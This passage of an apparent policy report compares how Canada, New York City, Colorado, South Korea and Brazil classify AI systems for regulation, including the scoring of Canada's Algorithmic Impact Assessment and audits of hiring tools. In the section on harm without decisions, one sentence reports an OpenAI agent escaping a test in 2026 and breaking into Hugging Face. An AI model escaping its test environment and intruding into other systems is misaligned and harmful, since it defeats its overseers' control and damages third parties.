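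### Cohere's "not both" rule and a chat assistant

Under the amendments, a system could be both general-purpose and high-impact. Cohere wanted each system to be one or the other, "but not both".

Suppose a company advertises a chat assistant for any task at work, including recruitment, and an employer uses it to rank 200 job applicants. Because recruitment is one of the intended uses, the assistant would have had both labels under the minister's text, but only one under Cohere's rule. The table uses the duties in the minister's text.

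| Duty | Both labels | General-purpose only | High-impact only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce foreseeable harms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help the public recognise AI-generated text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third-party assessment before release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Make sure that the system is reliable and robust | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give the employer an operating manual | Yes | No | Yes |
| Let users give feedback on performance | Yes | No | Yes |

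Cohere's recommendation did not specify which label would take precedence. If it was "general-purpose", the duties on reliability and the manual would no longer apply to the assistant but would still apply to a specialised ranking tool, although both rank the same 200 people. A maker of hiring software would then have a reason to add drafting and translation features and call its product general-purpose. Cohere's proposed definition would require a general-purpose system to be based on a general-purpose model and actually be able to serve many purposes, but hiring software built on a language model could meet it without much extra work.

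If the "high-impact" label took precedence, a single line advertising the assistant for recruitment would remove the third-party assessment and the labelling duty for every use of it. Because some employers use the assistant to sort CVs, newspaper readers would be less able to recognise articles written with it.

Cohere's other amendments would have widened the gap. They would have applied most general-purpose duties only to systems that pose a significant risk, and required the organisation that deploys a system, probably the employer in the hiring case, to assess the foreseeable harms. Cohere cited research showing that reducing bias in a model doesn't reliably reduce bias in the products built on it. This is a good reason to test the hiring use itself, but the duties written for that use don't apply if a general-purpose system can't also be classed as high-impact.

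A better argument for Cohere's rule is that it would avoid duplication. The two sets of duties required nearly identical assessments of foreseeable harm, so a company with both labels might have had to do the work twice. The government could have fixed this by accepting one assessment for both sets of duties.

The minister's version also applied to a seller that ruled out recruitment in all its materials. ISED expected many providers to prevent high-impact uses of their general-purpose systems, and this seller's chat assistant would probably have been classed only as general-purpose. The seller would still have had to assess and reduce the risks of any reasonably foreseeable use, and it is easy to foresee employers using a chat assistant to rank applicants. In the EU, a seller that consistently excludes recruitment can leave those risks to the employer. The seller's wording would have mattered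 less in Canada, because the general-purpose class, the lighter of the two that could have applied, still covered those risks.

### Views from civil society

Groups outside industry mostly thought the bill did too little. AI Governance and Safety Canada's *Feedback on the Minister's amendments and updated recommendations* (2024) called the changes "a significant improvement" and supported a list that the government could update by regulation, but recommended five further changes. OpenMedia wanted a ban on unacceptable uses, such as facial recognition in public places. The seven classes could not have banned any use, because a firm could keep selling a high-impact system as long as it met the law's requirements.

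The Canadian Association of Professional Employees, a union, wanted workers' rights written into the high-impact classes and asked Parliament to consider AIDA separately from the rest of Bill C-27. It also wanted the AI and Data Commissioner to be independent. The amendments would have kept the Commissioner inside ISED, which also promotes the AI industry, and Sookman criticised this too. Scassa objected to the speed of the process. She told a legal conference that the government was "making law on the fly", according to National Magazine's *Canada mustn't rush into legislating AI*.

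### The end of AIDA and Bill C-36

Bill C-27 died in committee when Parliament's session ended on 6 January 2025. Champagne had warned in his letter that failure to act would leave AI systems unregulated in Canada for "many more years".

The next government did not bring back the seven classes. On 4 June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national strategy, *AI for All*, and two bills on narrower problems followed within two weeks. Bill C-34 would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). Bill C-36 would replace the federal privacy law for private companies. *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Bennett Jones, describes that bill as a further step in carrying out the strategy.

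Bill C-36 revives the privacy part of Bill C-27 in a new form, without a separate AI act. Bill C-27 would have let people ask for an explanation when an automated system made a prediction, recommendation or decision that could significantly affect them. Bill C-36 also includes rights on automated decisions, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

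Rights of this kind can help a person question a decision, but unlike AIDA's proposed rules, they don't make a developer test its system before selling it. Some people may not get these rights at all. Canada's current federal privacy law protects job applicants only at federally regulated employers, such as banks and airlines. If Bill C-36 keeps that limit, it won't help someone whom a chat assistant ranks last for a job at a bakery.

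The bill has made little visible progress since the minister for AI, Evan Solomon, introduced it on 15 June 2026. In late August the official record, Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), showed it waiting for its second reading, with no debate yet. On 26 October the law professor Michael Geist (2026), in *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 280*, included privacy reform among the subjects before Parliament. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. If it passes, Parliament Audit does not expect it to take effect until about 2030.

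## Rules triggered by decisions about people in Canada, New York City and Colorado

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making stayed in force after AIDA lapsed in 2025. It applies to software the federal government uses to help officials make decisions about a person or a business. New York City regulates hiring tools on the same basis, and Colorado has passed two acts on software used in important decisions. All of these rules depend on the part software plays in a decision about somebody, so each needs a test for how large that part must be.

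### What counts as helping to decide in Canada

Canada's test is easy to meet. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies when a department uses a system to make or support an *administrative decision*, one that may affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Typical examples are decisions on benefits, permits, entry to Canada and government jobs. The directive applies even if the software only summarises an applicant's file for the officer who decides, so adding a token human reviewer doesn't take a system out of scope.

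The type of technology makes little difference either. The directive covers simple rule-based programs as well as machine learning, as long as they replace or assist human judgment. It does not cover a program that applies a fixed legal age limit or checks whether an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, because neither task involves judgment. A program that sorts applications by complexity, using criteria it has derived itself, is covered.

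In the EU, the provider of a system that only prepares material for a decision may be able to take it out of the high-risk class. A Canadian department generally can't exempt a system from the directive for that reason. The department has to assess the system, and few duties apply if the impact turns out to be small.

The directive also has large gaps in its coverage. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, or to the Canadian Armed Forces. It also excludes national security systems and any system that a department developed or bought before April 2020, unless the department has significantly modified it since. Using a model on a new group of people counts as a significant modification, but retraining it doesn't if its abilities stay much the same.

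The directive's start date may exclude Chinook, one of the government's most criticised tools. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how immigration officers have used Chinook since 2018 to view visa applications in condensed form. Immigration lawyers complained that refusals had become generic and ignored the evidence applicants sent in. The immigration department answers that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel, that it isn't AI and that it makes no decisions. The directive would cover a new tool even if it weren't AI and made no decisions, since showing an officer information from an applicant's file is enough. But Chinook is older than the directive's cut-off, so the directive would apply only if the department had significantly modified it.

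### The questionnaire and its arithmetic

Before a Canadian government department launches a system, it must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
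|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the wording of the questions. In the part on impact, officials rate the decision's possible effects on people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". They also state how long the effects could last and whether anyone could reverse them. The questions on data include whether the system uses personal information, how secret it is and who collected it. Under mitigation, officials say whether they test their data for bias, record each recommendation,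 train staff not to trust the system too readily and give people a way to challenge the result.

The points for risk add up to the raw score. The mitigation points don't reduce it one by one. They count only if they reach 80% of the maximum, and then they take 15% off:

- Mitigation below 80%: final score = raw points ÷ 169
- Mitigation at 80% or above: final score = 0.85 × raw points ÷ 169

Suppose a department has a system with 93 risk points, or 55% of the maximum. A score from 51% to 75% means Level III. If the system gets 61 of the 77 mitigation points, or 79%, its risk score is not reduced and it stays at Level III. One more point would bring mitigation above 80%, which would reduce the risk score to 0.85 × 55% = 46.75% and move the system to Level II.

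That one point has serious consequences under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The table lists the main duties in its 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Outside review | Who may decide | Approval to operate | Staff training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system alone | None | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system alone | None | Documentation |
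| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | Head of the department | Documentation and courses |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |

A department can also satisfy the review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. At Level II and above, it must tell people in plain language that it uses an automated system, and from Level III it must also publish a description of that system. At the lowest level, it need only publish a general explanation of common results, but at higher levels it must explain each refusal to the person refused.

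In the example, the department could let the system decide without any human involvement, and without approval from the department's head, because it had answered a mitigation question well. Measures such as record-keeping and consultation would have allowed it to remove the human decision-maker, who may have been the better safeguard.

Lowering a system's level for safeguards rewards departments that test their data and offer a proper appeal, and those departments will probably do less harm. But it also makes the level closer to a measure of risk than of impact. If a wrong refusal would leave a family without income, an audit trail makes the error easier to find but doesn't reduce the loss.

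The same 15% reduction can lower a system's level at every boundary. A system with a raw score of up to about 29% can end at Level I, and one with a raw score of up to about 88% can stay out of Level IV. Carrying out the duties for a system's level doesn't lower that level afterwards. The department would have to complete a new assessment to change it.

### How little of the score measures impact

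The impact questions carry 52 points, which is less than a third of the total and slightly fewer than the data questions carry. A system with the worst possible answers to every question about impact and the type of decision would have 60 points (52 + 8). If it scored nothing elsewhere, its score would be 35.5%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". No real system would score zero on everything else, but this one would need 25 more points from its project, algorithm, design or data to pass 50%. The scoring therefore favours a system that could ruin lives using a small, simple and well-kept set of data over one that draws on many sensitive sources.

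A system can also get a lower score when officials don't know an answer, because the Secretariat instructs them to choose the lowest-scoring option. If the officials in the example didn't know the answers to questions worth 9 of their 93 points, their system's score would fall to 84 points, or 49.7%, which would put it in Level II without any mitigation. A few questions have an "unsure" option with a box for an explanation, but departments would have more reason to find out the answers if unknown answers counted as high risk.

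The timing of the questionnaire limits both problems somewhat. A department completes it at the start of the design phase, when many mitigation questions concern only what officials plan to do. The department must complete it again before launch, based on the system it built, and publish that version. It must then review the answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

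Scores from different years aren't directly comparable. An older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool had a maximum of 126 risk points, so a system with 70 points scored 56% and was Level III. On the current scale, 70 points is 41% and Level II. The questions have also changed, so the same system might not get the same number of points today.

### Who checks a department's answers

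Departments assess their own systems, and outside experts check the result only at Levels II to IV, as the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* reflects. The government's *Complete the review checklist* has these reviewers consider whether officials answered every question accurately and whether any discrepancy points to a different level. If a department wrongly puts a system at Level I, the system skips the review that might have caught the error.

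One published example is a machine-learning model that helps staff manage their workload for Employment Insurance, which pays people who have lost their jobs. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the model a raw score of 30 and puts it at Level I, so it needed no peer review and no notice to claimants. The score may well be right, since officers deal with the files themselves, but the public has only the department's own assessment to rely on.

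For years, there were few assessments to check. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a Globe and Mail report that departments had submitted only one, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18 published assessments, and in 2024 the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reported 22.

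These numbers are small compared with the federal AI register, which the government first released in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 institutions. Dividing 22 by 409 would not give a compliance rate, because the counts come from different years and 86% of the registered systems serve the government's own staff. Many of those systems probably decide nothing about anyone, and some may predate April 2020. To find the missing assessments, one would have to know which systems support administrative decisions.

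The register doesn't make that easy. Das and colleagues found that its entries describe what a tool can do and who built it, but include little about how officials use their discretion, what training they have or how they deal with uncertain output. Such an entry can make a system look like a dependable office tool when it shapes decisions that people might want to contest. The study covers only the descriptions, so it can't show how much influence any of the systems has.

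### What a published assessment leaves out

Even a complete assessment may explain little about why harm could happen. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined an assessment of a tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. It criticized yes-or-no questions that required a subjective answer but left no room to explain it, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high. The assessment also did not describe the tool's training or design in detail, so outsiders could not suggest improvements or hold the designers responsible.

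The government has since addressed part of this criticism. The 2025 wording drops the question about high stakes and requires officials to explain how they chose each impact rating, describe the model, and say why they chose it. Officials still answer only yes or no on whether the algorithm will be difficult to interpret. The explanations help only if someone who knows the system reads them critically.

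The immigration department uses a system separate from Chinook to sort temporary visa applications by risk, which affects how officers handle them. The visa study by Das and colleagues compared the department's assessment of this system and a peer review by the National Research Council with Reddit discussions in which applicants described their experience.

The official documents emphasised transparency, safeguards and limited effects. Applicants often couldn't tell why officers had refused them or what was taking so long, and they used each other's cases to guess at the reasons. Their nationality and travel history also shaped how they experienced a procedure that the documents presented as uniform. Das and colleagues conclude that the assessment did not adequately capture the harm of waiting. The 2025 questions have the same weakness. Officials rate how long the effects of a decision will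 last, while the time before the decision appears mainly as a matter of service standards.

This evidence is limited because people who post about their visas online are probably more worried or unlucky than most applicants, and they can rarely know whether software affected their file. The study shows that a published assessment didn't help these people understand what was happening to them, but not that the department chose the wrong level. To check the level, researchers would need access to the systems so that they could answer the assessment's questions independently and compare the scores.

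### New York City's test for hiring tools

Private employers in Canada don't have to complete the questionnaire. New York City does impose duties on private employers that use software to choose among people, but the test for whether those duties apply is much harder to meet.

Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor check it for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation, but only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules limit this to three situations:

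- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer uses it as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other.
- The employer uses it to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a human decision.

Suppose an employer ranks 200 applicants by combining a software score, work experience and an interview, each counting for a third. The software score could easily decide who gets the job, but the employer doesn't need an audit because the score doesn't have more weight than any other criterion. If the employer raised the score's weight to 40% and lowered the other two to 30%, it would need one.

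When a manager looks at a score and then makes a choice, hardly any employer writes down how much weight each factor carried. The employer has to judge for itself how much the score mattered, and it avoids paying for an audit if it concludes that another factor mattered more. According to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, New York City narrowed the law's scope late in the drafting, after an earlier version had covered most hiring tools.

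The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's *impact ratio* is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. In US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so it doesn't stop an employer with a bad result from using the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination in hiring.

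### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how many employers were following the law soon after enforcement began. For the study, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers, looking for what a job applicant would be able to find. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The study can't establish whether the more than 95% of employers with no published audit broke the law. An employer may have no published audit because it doesn't use such software, because it judged that its software doesn't substantially assist anyone's discretion, or because it is breaking the law. The study calls the result "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

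The true compliance rate is unknown because nobody knew how many of the 391 employers used tools covered by the law. If all of them did, 4.6% published an audit. If only 36 did, half complied. If only the 18 with audits did, every employer complied. The study is therefore less informative about how employers behave than about the law, under which an outsider can't tell a careful employer from one that ignores its duties.

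Employers' discretion may also distort the published audits. Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a worse result had good reason to decide that its tool was out of scope and publish nothing.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit published under the law. By early November 2024, about 16 months after the law took effect, they had found 116. They report that the audits were very hard to find, so the real total may be higher, and an applicant who wants to know about a tool before applying may fail to find an audit that exists.

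Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who writes about hiring software, told SHRM that the law was "absolutely toothless" and that the low numbers didn't surprise her, given how much discretion employers have. A defender of the law could answer that enforcement is the job of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, not outsiders. The department can demand an employer's records and find out what software it uses, which students can't.

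The department made little use of that advantage. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of its enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and faulted both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks. The department had identified one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Three out of four test calls the auditors made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department.

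The Comptroller's figures are better evidence of violations than the student study, though they count only "possible" violations because the auditors had to apply the same vague test. They also show the weakness of relying on complaints, since an applicant who never received a notice doesn't know that software was involved and has no reason to complain. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement to follow and advises employers to prepare for it.

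### Colorado's first attempt

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, set a wider test. Under it, an AI system was "high-risk" if it made a *consequential decision* or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision was one that significantly affected someone's access to education, work, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the terms on which they got them.

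Colorado's act took the label "high-risk" from the EU but applied it based on the part a system played in a decision, rather than the system's intended purpose. It also borrowed some of the EU's exceptions, including one for narrow procedural tasks.

In Colorado, a system was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. This test was far wider than New York City's. An employer that gives a software score a third of the weight in a hiring decision would fall outside New York City's rule, but Colorado's rule covered that use because the score could change who got the job.

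Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by those systems. Developers would have had to tell deployers about a system's data, limits and known risks. Deployers would have had to run a risk management programme, complete impact assessments and tell people that a system was in use. Someone who received an unfavourable decision could have asked for the reasons, corrected wrong data and appealed, to a human reviewer if feasible. Small deployers would have been exempt from some of these duties.

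Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but urged the legislature to improve it before it took effect. He worried about the burden on technology companies and about a patchwork of state laws. He also objected that the act regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, while he thought discrimination law dealt mainly with intentional conduct. Businesses argued that the definitions were too broad and the paperwork too expensive, especially for small firms that only buy software.

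Supporters of the act, including consumer groups, replied that people can't protect themselves from a system they don't know about. Someone rejected by a landlord's screening software sees only the refusal, while the developer and the landlord can test the software. The objection about intent is also weaker for software than for people, because a program can treat groups very differently without anyone intending it. A law that required proof of intent would miss most of the cases that worried the act's supporters.

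Colorado's legislature first moved the act's start date from February to June 2026. It then repealed the act in May 2026, so no company ever had to complete an impact assessment under it.

### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the "high-risk" class and covers tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. Colorado still classifies tools by their part in a decision, but the wording now refers to what a tool does rather than what it could do. On an ordinary reading, a tool that could change an outcome doesn't materially influence a particular decision unless it makes a practical difference to that decision.

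Businesses have reason to prefer the new wording. Almost any information can alter a decision, so a bank could worry that the old test covered a program that only organized a loan file. Under the new wording, the bank can argue that the program contributed very little. The worry for consumers is that applicants don't know how a company's staff use a tool, so a company that wants to avoid the law can describe the tool as one input among many, as employers in New York City can.

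The table compares the tests using a tool that ranks 200 job applicants. It assumes that a federal department uses the tool in Canada and that a private employer uses it in New York City and Colorado.

| How the employer uses the ranking | Canadian directive | New York City | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the 180 lowest-ranked applications | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
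| A manager reads all 200 and gives the ranking a third of the weight | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Probably covered |
| A manager chooses first, then looks at the ranking and changes nothing | Probably covered | Not covered | Arguable | Probably not covered |

The software is the same in every row. Its vendor can't know which row a customer will be in, and a customer may move from one row to another during a busy week without noticing.

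### Measuring influence

An employer could measure a tool's influence. In a hypothetical trial, managers choose 20 of the 200 applicants for interviews without seeing the ranking. Other managers with similar experience then choose 20 after seeing it. Five of the 20 names differ between the two lists.

If the ranking caused the whole difference, it put five people on the interview list and took five off. That affected only 5% of the 200 applicants, but it changed who got a quarter of the interview places, and it decided whether each of those ten people got an interview. A court would have to decide which of these measures shows whether the influence was material, and the employer and a rejected applicant might each argue for a different one.

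Even this trial would be less precise than it seems. Two groups of managers would probably disagree about some applicants without any software, so the employer would have to repeat the comparison to separate the tool's effect from ordinary disagreement. The trial could also show almost no influence if the tool and the managers were biased in the same way. The tool would then change few outcomes but make biased choices look objective.

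Few employers have a reason to run such a trial, since a finding of strong influence could bring them under the law. An employer that measures nothing can say in good faith that its managers make up their own minds. Canada's directive avoids this problem by covering systems that give nearly any assistance with a decision and using the questionnaire to assess their impact. As a result, officials must answer 106 questions even for some systems that hardly matter. A government department can tolerate that, but the burden would be heavier for a small business with a single piece of hiring software.

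### Harm without a decision about anyone

All these tests depend on a decision about a person. The invented water plant controller from earlier could harm 10,000 people if it failed, but it controls valves and pumps. New York City's rules would not cover it because it isn't a hiring tool, and Colorado's would not because it doesn't influence a loan, a job or any other consequential decision. If a Canadian department ran it, the directive would probably not apply either, because opening a valve isn't an administrative decision about a client. Officials do rate possible damage to ecosystems in the Canadian questionnaire, but only for systems already covered by the directive because they help make decisions about people.

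General-purpose models can also do harm without making a decision about a person. A chat assistant that gives a user dangerous medical advice hasn't granted or refused that person anything. When an OpenAI agent escaped from a test in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, none of its many choices was a decision about a person's job, benefits or credit. The Canadian directive also excludes systems in test environments, and the government's guide lists research, brainstorming and drafting among the uses outside the directive.

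*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that the directive may extend to AI agents that delegate tasks or carry out transactions, since the directive covers systems that assist or replace an official's judgment. An agent that processes benefit claims would fit that description, and at Levels III and IV a person would have to make the final decision on each claim. The same agent could also leak claimants' files or attack another department's computers, and neither involves deciding a claim. The department might assess those risks because the agent also handles claims, but the directive would not require it to assess an identical agent that only maintained its servers.

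## South Korea's law and Brazil's bill

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers AI used to make decisions about people and AI used in machinery, such as the controller of a water plant. Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 would do the same. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies has not voted on it yet. Both start from a list of sensitive uses, much like the EU's, and add separate rules for powerful general-purpose models.

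### South Korea's ten areas

The Korean act names ten areas in which an AI system can be *high-impact*:

- energy supply
- drinking water
- health care
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric information in criminal investigations
- decisions with a major effect on a person's rights, such as hiring and lending
- transport
- decisions by public bodies, such as who qualifies for a service
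- the assessment of pupils in schools

The government can add areas by decree. It chose not to when drafting the decree that accompanies the act, according to Min in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*.

Being in one of these areas isn't enough. Andrew Eichen, in an article for the privacy association IAPP, describes the two-step test in the science ministry's guidelines. A business first checks whether its system's use falls in a listed area, and then whether the system could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. For decisions about individuals, the business must also consider in the second step whether the decision greatly changes someone's rights and whether they could recover from the harm. It must complete the test before deployment and record its reasoning.

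A business that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the ministry to confirm. Under the decree, as summarised in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), the ministry considers how the system is used and how widely, and how severe and frequent its effects on basic rights are. Frequency is close to probability, so the high-impact class depends partly on risk, despite its name. The ministry's answer is guidance and doesn't bind a court. If a rejected borrower sued, a court could therefore find that a lender's software was high-impact even though the ministry had confirmed that it wasn't.

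### How a human reviewer changes the class

Having a manager check a hiring tool's output would often take the tool out of South Korea's high-impact class, but not out of the EU's high-risk class. Eichen writes that the South Korean guidelines generally treat a system as not high-impact if someone with proper authority reviews its output in substance and makes the final decision. The system is more likely to be high-impact if the review is only a formality. Medical devices are an exception because their class depends on a separate law on digital medical products.

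This rewards employers that take review seriously. But human supervision is also one of the duties for high-impact systems, so an employer that provides it can escape the other duties, such as explaining results and managing risks. As with New York City's law on hiring tools, outsiders also can't see how carefully a manager reads a ranking. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee, told a seminar in November that the criteria remain unclear when staff merely consult an AI score. She also said it was unclear whether the act covers insurance pricing, automated investing and personnel decisions other than hiring, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

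Kang raised a more basic problem, which is that the act may not cover lenders that build their own software. The act applies to businesses that *provide* AI or AI-based services. A bank could argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally, so it has no duties under the act, not even to tell applicants that software assessed them. Kang did not endorse this argument but wanted the government to rule it out. Eichen reads the duty to notify people more broadly and thinks it probably applies when a business uses a high-impact system to deliver a service.

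If the bank's argument worked, it could avoid the act by building a scoring model instead of buying one from a vendor, who would have a developer's duties. The EU closed this gap by treating a firm's use of its own system as putting that system into service.

The government at first interpreted high-impact AI, the class at the centre of the law, very narrowly. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported in January that officials took it to mean fully automated systems in the listed areas. They knew of no such service in the country when the law took effect, though vehicles that drive themselves without human help in at least some conditions (level 4 and above) could qualify later.

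### The duties for high-impact systems

Developers of high-impact systems, and businesses that use them to serve customers, must manage the risks, explain results where technically feasible, protect users, provide human supervision and keep records for five years. They must publish the main points on their websites. They must also "make efforts" to assess the effects on fundamental rights, which is weaker than a duty to assess them.

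South Korea divides this work between the developer and the business that deploys the system, while the EU puts most of it on the provider. The developer tests the system in general, and the deploying business handles complaints and tests the system again in the setting where it is used. A deploying business that hasn't materially changed the system can rely on the developer's measures for risk management, explanation and user protection, but it must supervise the system and keep records itself.

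A business that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system counts as a developer under the guidelines. A start-up that makes a hiring tool from a large language model would have to document the model's architecture and training data, which it may never have seen.

### Models trained with 10^26 FLOP

The act's other main class, *high-performance* AI, has separate safety duties. A model must meet three conditions:

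- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP in total
- it represents the state of the art
- it could have a broad and significant effect on life, safety or fundamental rights

South Korea's threshold is a total of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Several English summaries, including Lee's, incorrectly describe it as a speed in operations per second. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example is above the EU's threshold but below South Korea's. A model trained on the same text would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26.

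Developers of these models must assess risks throughout a model's life and update the assessments every quarter. The team that does this must be independent of the development and business staff. Developers must tell the ministry about a serious safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe their initial response within seven days and report within 15 days on how they resolved it. The guidelines count loss of control over a model as such an incident.

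In January the government believed that no model in the world met all three conditions. The ministry doesn't appear to have named one since, but its January view is not a reliable basis for judging December's models. If the training compute of frontier models doubles every six months, as an estimate cited by Ansari suggests, it has more than tripled since January. The other two conditions would still let the ministry exclude a model above the threshold.

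South Korea's three conditions all have to hold, so the ministry can't designate a capable model below the threshold, as the EU can.

### Systems under both tracks and under neither

One class depends on use and the other on the model, so both sets of duties can apply to the same product. In the table, any model above the threshold is assumed to meet the other two conditions as well.

| System | High-impact | High-performance |
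|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant on a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, rejecting job applicants without human review | Yes | Yes |
| The same assistant, suggesting recipes | No | Yes |
| Small model that refuses loans without human review | Yes | No |
| Small distilled model that writes and runs its own computer code | No | No |

Only the act's transparency duties for generative AI, such as labelling output, would apply to the coding model. Those duties help people recognise AI-generated content but don't require anyone to test what the model can do.

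The safety duties normally belong to the company that trained the model, but they can pass to a business that substantially modifies it. Eichen's examples include retraining at least a third of the parameters and integrating the model with a high-impact system. The start-up with the hiring tool might therefore have to assess a frontier model's risks every quarter, although only the original developer can examine how the model works.

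### The argument over the law's reach

Min, who works on privacy law, called the draft decree of September 2025 "largely an empty shell". The government had not extended the list of areas, had set the compute threshold so high that few models would meet it, and had postponed fines. Min also thought that businesses using AI would escape most responsibility once the developer had met its duties. The later guidelines weaken that last point because they leave such businesses with some duties. The rest of the criticism has held up well, given that the government could identify neither a high-impact service nor a high-performance model when the law took effect.

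The government replies that it wants minimal regulation and a base to build on. "It passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going," said Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy. He promised to work with smaller firms on their concerns, and the ministry has opened a help desk. This is a reasonable way to introduce a vague law, but officials will learn little about whether the duties work if no system is subject to them.

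Fines will not begin until at least January 2027, and the government may extend the delay. It is also holding off on most investigations until then. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a summary by the US International Trade Administration, notes an exception for serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations.

Even after the delay, the highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. According to the law firm Cooley, companies can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, refusing an inspection or disobeying a corrective order. A company that never writes a risk management plan would therefore not be fined unless it ignored an order to write one. The order is a stronger threat than the fine, because the ministry can suspend a service that endangers safety.

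Korean start-ups have the opposite complaint. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, which Lee cites, 98% of 101 AI start-ups didn't feel ready to comply. Both complaints can be true, because a small firm that isn't covered may still have to pay a lawyer to find that out. South Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree's lack of clarity would create loopholes.

Members of parliament have begun to propose changes. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, which could cover some dangerous models below 10^26 FLOP. Another would expand the high-impact class to include software that assigns tasks to workers or manages them. This would settle one of the questions Kang raised.

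### Brazil's banned and high-risk uses

The bill before Brazil's National Congress would create two risk classes for AI uses, excessive-risk and high-risk, and ban uses in the first. A firm could classify its own system through a *preliminary assessment*, a simplified self-assessment before release or use. Article 12 makes this assessment optional for most systems but treats it as good practice, and doing one can earn the firm benefits such as priority when an outside body checks its compliance. An authority could ask to see the assessment and, after hearing from the firm, reclassify the system.

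A listed system would still be high-risk if a firm skipped the assessment, but the authorities would have no document to check. The developer or deployer of a high-risk system must then assess its effects on fundamental rights more fully and publish the conclusions.

Article 13 bans seven kinds of use:

- inducing people to behave in ways that harm themselves or others
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities to the same end
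- judging from people's traits or past behaviour whether they will commit crimes
- making or spreading child sexual abuse material
- unfair social scoring by public authorities
- autonomous weapons
- real-time biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for the police

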